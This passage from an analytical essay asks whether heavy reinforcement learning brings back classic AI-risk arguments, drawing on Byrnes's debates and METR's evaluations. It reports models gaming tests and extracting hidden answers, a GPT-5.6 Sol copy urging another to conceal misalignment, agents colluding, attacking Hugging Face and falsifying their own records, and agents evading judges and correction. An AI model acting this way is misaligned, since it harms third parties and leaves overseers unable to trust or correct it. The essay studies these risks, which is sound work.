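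This is good but not conclusive evidence for the character explanation, because the model may have learned to cheat only when the instruction is present. *Countdown-Code* (2026) supports this alternative. It trained two small Qwen models with an extra sentence in the prompt that pointed them to the loophole, and they cheated almost every time. When the sentence was removed, the cheating nearly disappeared. A habit tied to a particular prompt would have little chance to spread, whether or not the model treated cheating as wrong.

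Jose and Stastny's main experiment supports the same conclusion. Before RL, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. After RL, models trained this way were more misaligned than models that cheated but had never seen the documents. If a model's stated view of cheating determined which character it became, the documents should have worked as well as excusing the cheat in the prompt.

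Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already strongly associated cheating with bad character. They think the documents may even have strengthened that association. In a separate experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that had no earlier connection to it. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those views. This supports the character explanation, since the models learned the link between two traits from text, and RL on one trait brought out the other. But it also means that asking a model what it thinks of cheating is a poor way to predict how RL will change the model.

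Results for this remedy are mixed. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of capability

Tests of commercial models give larger and more realistic examples, but they rarely isolate the effect of RL. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up for running agents (METR, 2026). METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer.

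The cheating was common enough to make the main measurement unreliable. This was the model's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measure of what the model can do.

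To search for hidden tests or answers, a model has to work out how it will be scored on a new task, which takes more than a fixed trick. This behavior fits a model that aims at reward, or one with a broad habit of looking for whatever checks its work. But METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and it didn't compare GPT-5.6 Sol with a version that had received less RL.

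Differences in capability complicate the comparison even more. Suppose two agents are equally willing to cheat, and each does so in half of the tasks where it finds a loophole. If the weaker agent finds a loophole in 4 per cent of tasks and the stronger one in 40 per cent, they will cheat in 2 and 20 per cent of tasks. Someone who saw only those rates might wrongly conclude that the stronger agent was ten times as dishonest.

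Researchers disagree about how much this explains. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown presents his colleague Stephen McAleer's view that agents trained with a lot of RL are more goal-oriented and harder to align, as well as more capable. Brown agrees that greater capability makes the problem harder, but he thinks it amplifies familiar faults such as reward hacking rather than creating a fundamentally different problem. The high cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with both views. The o3 experiment is more informative because it compares how the same checkpoint behaves under different beliefs about the grader. A late checkpoint's greater skill at using the tool therefore can't by itself explain why it keeps its promise when it thinks the grader rewards honesty.

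A low rate of detected cheating could also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR said it might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol. It took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. In one incident that OpenAI shared, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

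### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined their messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

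Many of the agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks, but they still tried to get a passing score from the automatic scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method as well as their answers. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they spent days looking for ways to make their work appear legitimate. OpenAI had not included a check on the method, and METR understands that the agents' existing answers would have passed. If the agents had only been repeating a habit of submitting whatever passes, they could have stopped there. Instead, they acted on a false belief about the scorer, as we would expect of systems that aim at a good score.

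At least a fifth of the agents METR examined showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, which also supports this. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Scores in an evaluation like this one don't normally change a model's weights, so if the agents were aiming at something, it was a passing mark, or what they took to be one, rather than an actual training reward.

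But an agent that cared only about its own score would not have taken part in everything that followed. Some agents ran experiments for the group that risked making them fail their own tasks. METR found that they joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. Volunteers gained nothing for their own scores by helping, though some had little to lose. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little budget left, and told at least one that it already had no chance of a passing score.

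Human text is an obvious source for the agents' cooperative behaviour. They expressed excitement when they discovered other agents, assigned each other tasks, pressured reluctant members and appealed to the good of the group. People in shared trouble do the same, and a model that has learned to predict people could behave as they do. RL may also have contributed. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, so training could have rewarded this kind of cooperation before the evaluation began.

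The agents treated it as a risk that the scorer would read their actions, but seemingly not that it might read their reasoning, even though both were in the same record. This suggests a more specific habit, though METR isn't sure what caused it. METR mentions that OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, so RL may have taught them that scorers don't read it. They might also have learned this from the published paper about the evaluation, or from general knowledge of how such scorers work.

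All three explanations therefore fit part of the incident, and METR couldn't determine how much each contributed. Its team had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and worked under an agreement that let OpenAI redact non-public information. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. METR has separately proposed that investigations should look into this, including, The Decoder reports, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs. An experiment like the one on o3, varying the agents' beliefs about the scorer, would test more directly what they wanted. METR could not run one on the unreleased model that played the largest part because it had no access to that model.

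## The case that the old arguments return as reinforcement learning grows

Byrnes argues that language models are still mostly imitators, yet he is one of the most pessimistic safety researchers. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 90 per cent. He accepts that today's models are mostly friendly, but he worries that imitation can't make AI as capable as developers want, and that AI built with whatever method can will behave as the older arguments predicted.

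He set out his reasoning in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, and a "ruthless sociopath" here is a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its aims, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The argument has four premises:

1. To go far beyond human knowledge, a system has to select its actions and ideas by their outcomes, because it has no human examples to copy.
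2. The more a system learns from such selection, the less influence the human-text prior has on it.
3. What replaces the prior is ruthless pursuit of whatever objective does the selecting, unless designers find a way to prevent this.
4. Nobody yet knows how to write an objective that a very capable system could safely pursue in this way.

Byrnes defends the first premise by asking how an AI could found and run an innovative company for years. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something has to explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks that in practice the AI must either copy what skilled people do or search for actions that bring about something it wants.

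He therefore expects superintelligence to be ruthless whether or not it comes from language models. In his view, if language models always get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never reach superintelligence, and developers will eventually build it from another kind of AI that selects by outcomes. If someone does get language models to go far beyond human text, that will also be by adding selection by outcomes. He thinks a new kind of AI is the likelier route, so his argument doesn't depend on companies spending more on RL for language models, though it would apply if that spending succeeded.

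*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* gave a narrower warning in December 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models were new. It accepted RLHF that makes a model more helpful, but objected to "open-ended RL", which aims to make a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. A model that only imitates people is under little pressure to surpass them or to plan ahead, while open-ended RL rewards both. The post also warned that models' written reasoning would no longer reliably show how they reach their answers.

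One commenter there replied that, for any given level of ability, a weaker base model with RL and visible reasoning is safer than a stronger one that does everything internally. The post's author answered that the level of ability isn't fixed, and that the first priority should be to avoid reaching a dangerous one. Both points are reasonable, but the commenter is comparing two ways of building the same capability, while the author is warning about a method that lets developers build more of it.

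### Models sealed in a box

Byrnes argues for dilution mainly through a thought experiment. Someone puts millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world to work in, and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity went through something similar. People in 30,000 BC had roughly our brains and no textbooks, and their descendants invented writing, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes asks what would have to happen in the box for the models to make comparable progress.

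Language models could write down their discoveries and read them back, without any change to their weights. Byrnes doesn't think this would work, because they do badly with a large body of connected ideas that is entirely absent from their training. His example is linear algebra, where matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors all depend on one another. He doubts that a model trained before the subject existed could answer tricky questions about it just from material in its context.

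The alternative is to keep updating the weights, which requires some rule for deciding which new ideas to learn. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, Byrnes expects their mistakes to compound. For example, if one accepted idea in a thousand is wrong and a new result relies on a thousand earlier ones, the chance that it relies on at least one mistake is about 63 per cent. He concludes that the rule must include a test of whether ideas lead to good results. After enough centuries, nearly everything the models had learned would have come from that test, and very little from the human text they started with. In the *Doom Debates* interview he says of these updates that "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both".

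However, the test need not reward ruthlessness. Byrnes says in the interview that mathematicians built their subject largely without feedback from the world, by working out what made sense to them. He attributes this to the RL and planning in human brains. But if the models in the box kept only ideas they had validly proved, they would be selecting by results under a rule that does not reward deception. Selecting whole agents would be more dangerous, because if the box kept copies of whichever model produced the most proofs, a model could gain by taking the others' computing time.

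The box is also sealed, whereas developers at a real company can stop training, inspect their models and add new human text. Byrnes seals it to find out whether the models could make progress without people, which he thinks a superintelligence must be able to do. The thought experiment is therefore a good test of full independence but a poor guide to the next few rounds of training, in which people still choose the tasks and check some of the results.

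### Whether imitators could invent things

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. If a box of language models achieved less than a box of humans, that would show that the models imitate humans badly, not that imitation has a limit. People also invent things without being ruthless, because they have social instincts. A model that had learned to invent and care about others as people do might go far beyond existing knowledge without becoming the system Byrnes fears.

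Byrnes answers with an imaginary student, Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but not the learning in between. Training on a thousand students' diaries would teach the model category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field nobody has invented yet. He compares this to trying to reproduce the way AlphaZero improves through self-play by imitating records of that improvement.

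The commenter also suggests that capable adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent anything, given enough effort and very good notes. Byrnes disagrees. He thinks that if a series of newcomers had one hour each to develop linear algebra, all of them would run out of time before understanding the notes well enough to add to them.

This example is less convincing for language models than for people, since a model can process a long textbook in much less than an hour. Byrnes therefore has to claim that processing the text isn't enough, however fast the model does it. Developers could test this by removing a branch of mathematics from the training text, giving the finished model a textbook on it, and seeing whether the model could extend the subject. A success would count against his claim about notes, although one branch of mathematics is far less than the centuries of new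 fields he has in mind.

In earlier work, Cohen and Hutter described how a reward-seeking agent could cause a catastrophe, but in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* they argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to produce ruthlessness either. If imitation learners can become more capable than he thinks, his first premise is false, and one route to very capable AI may avoid the danger he describes. But companies could still choose RL if it produced very capable AI sooner.

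### How quickly human text loses its influence

Dilution can mean that human text makes up a shrinking share of what a model has learned, or that behaviour learned from human text disappears. If every century in the box added as much training data as the models started with, human text would be half of the total after one century and about 1 per cent after a hundred. A shrinking share doesn't imply that the behaviour disappears, because new training can leave old behaviour unchanged or even reinforce it.

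Suppose a dishonest way of working starts with a share of 1 in 10,000, and each round of selection raises its odds relative to honest work by 1 per cent. Its share reaches one half after about 930 rounds. If developers add character training to every round that lowers the odds by 1 per cent, the dishonest share never rises above its starting point. If selection instead raises the odds by 2 per cent and character training still lowers them by 1 per cent, the dishonest share reaches one half after about 940 rounds. The result depends on which pressure is stronger, however much of the training data is new.

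Another commenter on the essay, who works on continual learning, makes a similar objection. They think there is a more than 50 per cent chance that a good character would withstand long RL and other learning if continued training maintained it, though they are less sure about superintelligence. They point out that people interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. Someone who works hard towards a target usually notices if reaching it has begun to harm what they care about, and a model could check its own learning in the same way.

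Omohundro's argument that a system will protect its goals even partly supports this, because a system that began with good values would have a reason to protect those too. This would help only if the values were good before the system could defend them, and if the system could recognize which updates threatened them. Recognizing them is difficult if each update changes the values only slightly.

Byrnes thinks such proposals leave the problematic part unspecified. He argues that continual learning needs some standard of success to keep it from going wrong, and that with enough learning this standard will outweigh the niceness left over from pretraining. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that a friendly starting point will last by itself, but it is weaker against the proposal to keep training character, because then the standard of success includes character. The dispute is then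 about whether developers can measure character well enough, which is part of his fourth premise.

Slow returns to RL also limit dilution for now, because each episode teaches a model little. In the interview, Byrnes describes current RL as a sprinkling of consequentialism on a mostly imitative model, and he thinks a cautious developer can gain some capability this way. He also says that companies have learned to limit the ruthlessness it brings. But he expects someone to invent a more efficient method, which would remove the protection that slow returns provide.

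When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Byrnes gave three results that would at least confuse him:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RLVR from random weights, and got a system that wasn't ruthless.
- He would probably be confused if RLVR went so far that a model's reasoning was no longer in any recognizable language, and the model still wasn't ruthless.
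- He would maybe be confused if RL-trained models regularly found solutions that their base models had almost no chance of producing, say 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and weren't ruthless either.

To his credit, he answers the question, but a friendly model trained with moderate RL could not produce any of these results. His view allows for such models, so their good behaviour is little evidence against it. Bad behaviour in today's models is likewise only weak evidence for what he expects of a much more independent learner.

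### People as a counterexample

Humans are an obvious difficulty for the third premise. Byrnes holds that human brains work by RL and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social drives that evolution built into the brain's reward function, which make kindness and fitting in rewarding in themselves. So even on his account, selection by outcomes doesn't always produce ruthlessness, though it does when the objective lacks something like these drives. He has spent years trying to work out how the drives operate.

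An RL agent that merely watches people learns about them without gaining any reason to act like them. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* illustrates this with a man called Ahmed who is queueing for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns facts from watching him, such as that people who queue here get ice cream. Most people also feel a slight pull to do as Ahmed does, especially if they like him. Pretraining has a stronger effect of this kind, because when a language model learns to predict what a person writes next, it also learns to write it.

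A language model that starts RL already has human habits, so it isn't in the position of that observer. It is unclear whether those habits can substitute for people's social drives. A person's drives keep supplying reward throughout life, while habits from pretraining are only a starting point that later rewards can change. This difference supports Byrnes, but it also suggests that including some equivalent of the drives in the reward could help.

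One commenter on Byrnes's essay challenges the premise on different grounds. A planner follows its own learned evaluation, as Turner argued about AlphaZero, and that evaluation could be based on concepts such as promise-keeping and prudence. The commenter also warns that a long search may find plans that score very highly for "obedience" without being obedient. But a planner that exploits errors in its own model of the world will also fail at ordinary tasks, so developers have to reduce such errors anyway, and their methods might also make good goals more robust.

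Byrnes argues that a system can be ruthless even if RL doesn't make it a perfect maximizer. It can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences and want something other than its exact reward, and still be ruthless because it lacks concern for people. A system that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. This makes his conclusion independent of Bostrom's claim about reward maximizers, and much harder to refute with Turner's objection. But he then needs a reason to expect the system to lack concern for people. His reason for an agent that learns without human examples is that nothing gave it that concern, while for a language model he has to show that training would remove it.

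### Silver and Sutton's plan for rewards

The clearest recent proposal for AI that learns mainly from outcomes is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that systems trained on human data are approaching the limits of what they can learn from it, and that new agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. Byrnes agrees with this forecast but strongly disagrees with their account of how to keep such agents under control.

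Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from things that a computer can measure in the world, such as profit, exam results, heart rate or energy use. No single measure would suit what different users want, so a second neural network would choose and combine measures for each request. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be a Spanish exam result. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and developers would use these reports to correct the network that sets the rewards. They suggest that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning this way.

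Byrnes looks for ways an agent could score well on these measures without giving users what they want. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching it off.

The paint shaker isn't a serious objection on its own, because the user would complain and the reward would change. Silver and Sutton include user feedback for this reason. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today. If the boat in CoastRunners goes round in circles, its programmers can change the reward and train it again. He expects correction to fail once an agent can plan well in the real world. Such an agent would foresee the correction and plan around it, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home. It might then hide what it was doing until nobody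 could stop it.

Making user satisfaction the top-level goal doesn't avoid the problem, because an agent can influence what users report. For a bad reward to lead to catastrophe, the agent must still want to keep scoring well, understand how people would correct it and be able to stop them. These are Bostrom's conditions for instrumental drives, with a real-world reward in place of the final goal. Byrnes doesn't prove that every agent trained this way would meet these conditions. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue long-term goals in the world with great skill, so they can hardly rely on those agents lacking foresight.

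### Whether a capable model could judge behaviour

If nobody can write a safe objective in code, developers might use a capable AI model to judge an agent's behavior. The model could read everything the agent does and lower the reward for deception or harm. A commenter on the February essay expects future rewards to include such judgments from equally capable AIs, and thinks they could play the role that other people's opinions played in human evolution. People who seemed untrustworthy lost allies, which may help explain why most people today are not sociopaths.

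Byrnes replies that an agent can learn to satisfy a judge without learning to behave well. He cites a 2022 attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. Researchers trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won by finding positions in which KataGo made serious blunders, even though it wasn't good at Go itself. Byrnes expects an agent under strong RL to find similar blind spots in any learned judge.

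A simple calculation shows why both sides find their position obvious. Suppose honest work gets a reward of 0.8, an undetected cheat gets 1, and a detected cheat gets −10. If the judge detects a fraction p of cheats, the average reward for cheating is 1 − 11p, which is less than 0.8 whenever p is above about 1.8 per cent. Even a poor judge is therefore enough to make cheating in general a bad strategy. But if the judge never detects one kind of cheat, that kind always gets 1, and RL will favour it once the agent has found it. KataGo had such a blind spot, though it was otherwise extremely strong.

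The KataGo result is strong evidence against relying on a judge that stays the same while an agent trains against it, but it is less relevant to a judge that improves too. Brown and McAleer describe a proposal for such a judge, in which one model generates attempts to fool a grader while the grader trains to catch them. McAleer would then use the grader throughout RL. Training the grader this way requires knowing when an attempt has fooled it, so it works for tasks with a known answer. Developers would have to hope that the grader's skill carried over to other tasks.

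Byrnes expects a judge to do badly when the agent it is judging moves beyond human knowledge. He compares the judge to a model trained only on text from before 1930 and then asked about the ethics of anonymous social media accounts. An honest guide could explain the background to that model, but the judge would have to rely on explanations from the agent it is judging. This is a good objection to using judges for an agent that spends centuries in the sealed box. It applies much less to a coding agent that edits a test file, since a judge can recognize that without any new concepts.

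Byrnes argues that human evolution shouldn't favor kind people over clever schemers, since a schemer could copy whatever a kind person does when kindness pays and betray people when it doesn't. The commenter thinks this would fail in practice because chances to cheat safely may be rare, keeping up a false front takes effort, and people read one another well. The commenter adds that developers can see far more of an AI than people see of their friends. Byrnes doesn't think a false front takes much thought, since people easily switch between discussing a television character and the actor who plays them. He thinks lying is tiring mainly for people who feel bad about it.

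He also doubts that reading a model's internal activity would solve the problem. If developers found scheming and trained the same way again, they would get another schemer. If they penalized the signs of scheming, the model might learn to hide its thoughts. Detecting scheming would still be valuable because a company could decide not to release the model, but the company would not learn from this how to build a better one.

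### Views between alarm and reassurance

If Brown is right that more RL mainly amplifies familiar faults, methods that work on today's faults might also work on larger ones. He and McAleer agree that a small amount of RLHF after a long RL run is not enough, since the model might behave well only in situations that resemble that last stage of training. But McAleer expects capable agents to outsmart the simpler models that monitor them, while Brown thinks weaker models may still succeed because monitoring is easier than doing the task.

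Brown's position fits the evidence from current models at least as well as Byrnes's does. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is a larger version of a problem developers already knew about. But a problem can become unmanageable without changing in kind. If monitors miss one cheat in a hundred, the consequences are small when the worst cheat is a false test result, but severe when it is an attack on another company. Byrnes's point about correction is also about degree, because an agent can gradually get better at avoiding correction until people can no longer correct it at all.

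Turner concedes that very long RL on outcomes could be a very bad idea, which puts him closer to Byrnes than the title of his essay suggests. He still doubts whether it leads to disaster by default, but that is mostly a doubt about the third premise, since a system can be an agent without being ruthless.

A reply to Turner in the same discussion argues that if imitation with little RL can produce models that do safety research about as well as people, those models could work on the problem before developers need the more dangerous training. Byrnes answered a similar suggestion by saying that capable people could already do this work but mostly don't. He guesses that perhaps a thousand times as much money and effort goes into making RL agents more powerful as into making them safe, and he sees no reason why the models would be assigned differently. He is predicting what companies will choose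 to do, so a company or government could prove him wrong by choosing differently.

### Old conclusions and old mechanisms

The claim that the old arguments return combines two claims that need different evidence. The first concerns the arguments' conclusions, that advanced systems will resist shutdown, gather resources and disregard people. The second concerns their mechanism, that the systems will plan towards an objective they acquired through selection by outcomes and will retain little of what they learned from people. The table compares Byrnes's two routes with the four assumptions behind "RL from scratch".

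| Assumption | A new kind of AI | A language model that selects by outcomes for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Blank start | Likely, but not essential | No, though the influence of human text may fade |
| Reward-only goals | Not strictly, if nothing gives it concern for people | Only if selection by outcomes overwhelms its other values |
| Explicit planning | Yes | Yes, whether built in or learned |
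| Continued learning | Yes | Yes, with lasting changes to the weights |

Continued learning matters much more to Byrnes's argument than it did to Bostrom or to Omohundro's survival argument. Byrnes thinks it could turn a model that began with human text into one that hardly depends on that text. On this account, if a company trains a model with a lot of RL, then freezes its weights and releases it, the model has made only part of that change, even if it has become a strong planner.

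The mechanism behind the old arguments can return without their conclusions following. Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips, because AlphaZero's single-minded pursuit of a win harms nobody as long as its actions are only moves on a board. Shapira also says in the interview that using coding agents has made him stop expecting an AI asked to make coffee to set about optimizing the universe. The agents he uses finish the task and wait for the next one. RL helped make them useful, and so far it hasn't made them pursue every task without limit.

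The old arguments' conclusions can also hold without the mechanism those arguments assumed. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company's systems partly out of what looked like loyalty to their group, which they could have learned from human text. A model could also resist shutdown because RL had rewarded it for finishing tasks, even if most of its character remained recognizably human. Developers who watched only for a cold maximizer might miss such behavior, and those who took it as proof that the model had become one would draw the wrong lesson. The cause matters because better role models in the training text might help with group loyalty learned from text but do almost nothing about shutdown resistance that came from RL.
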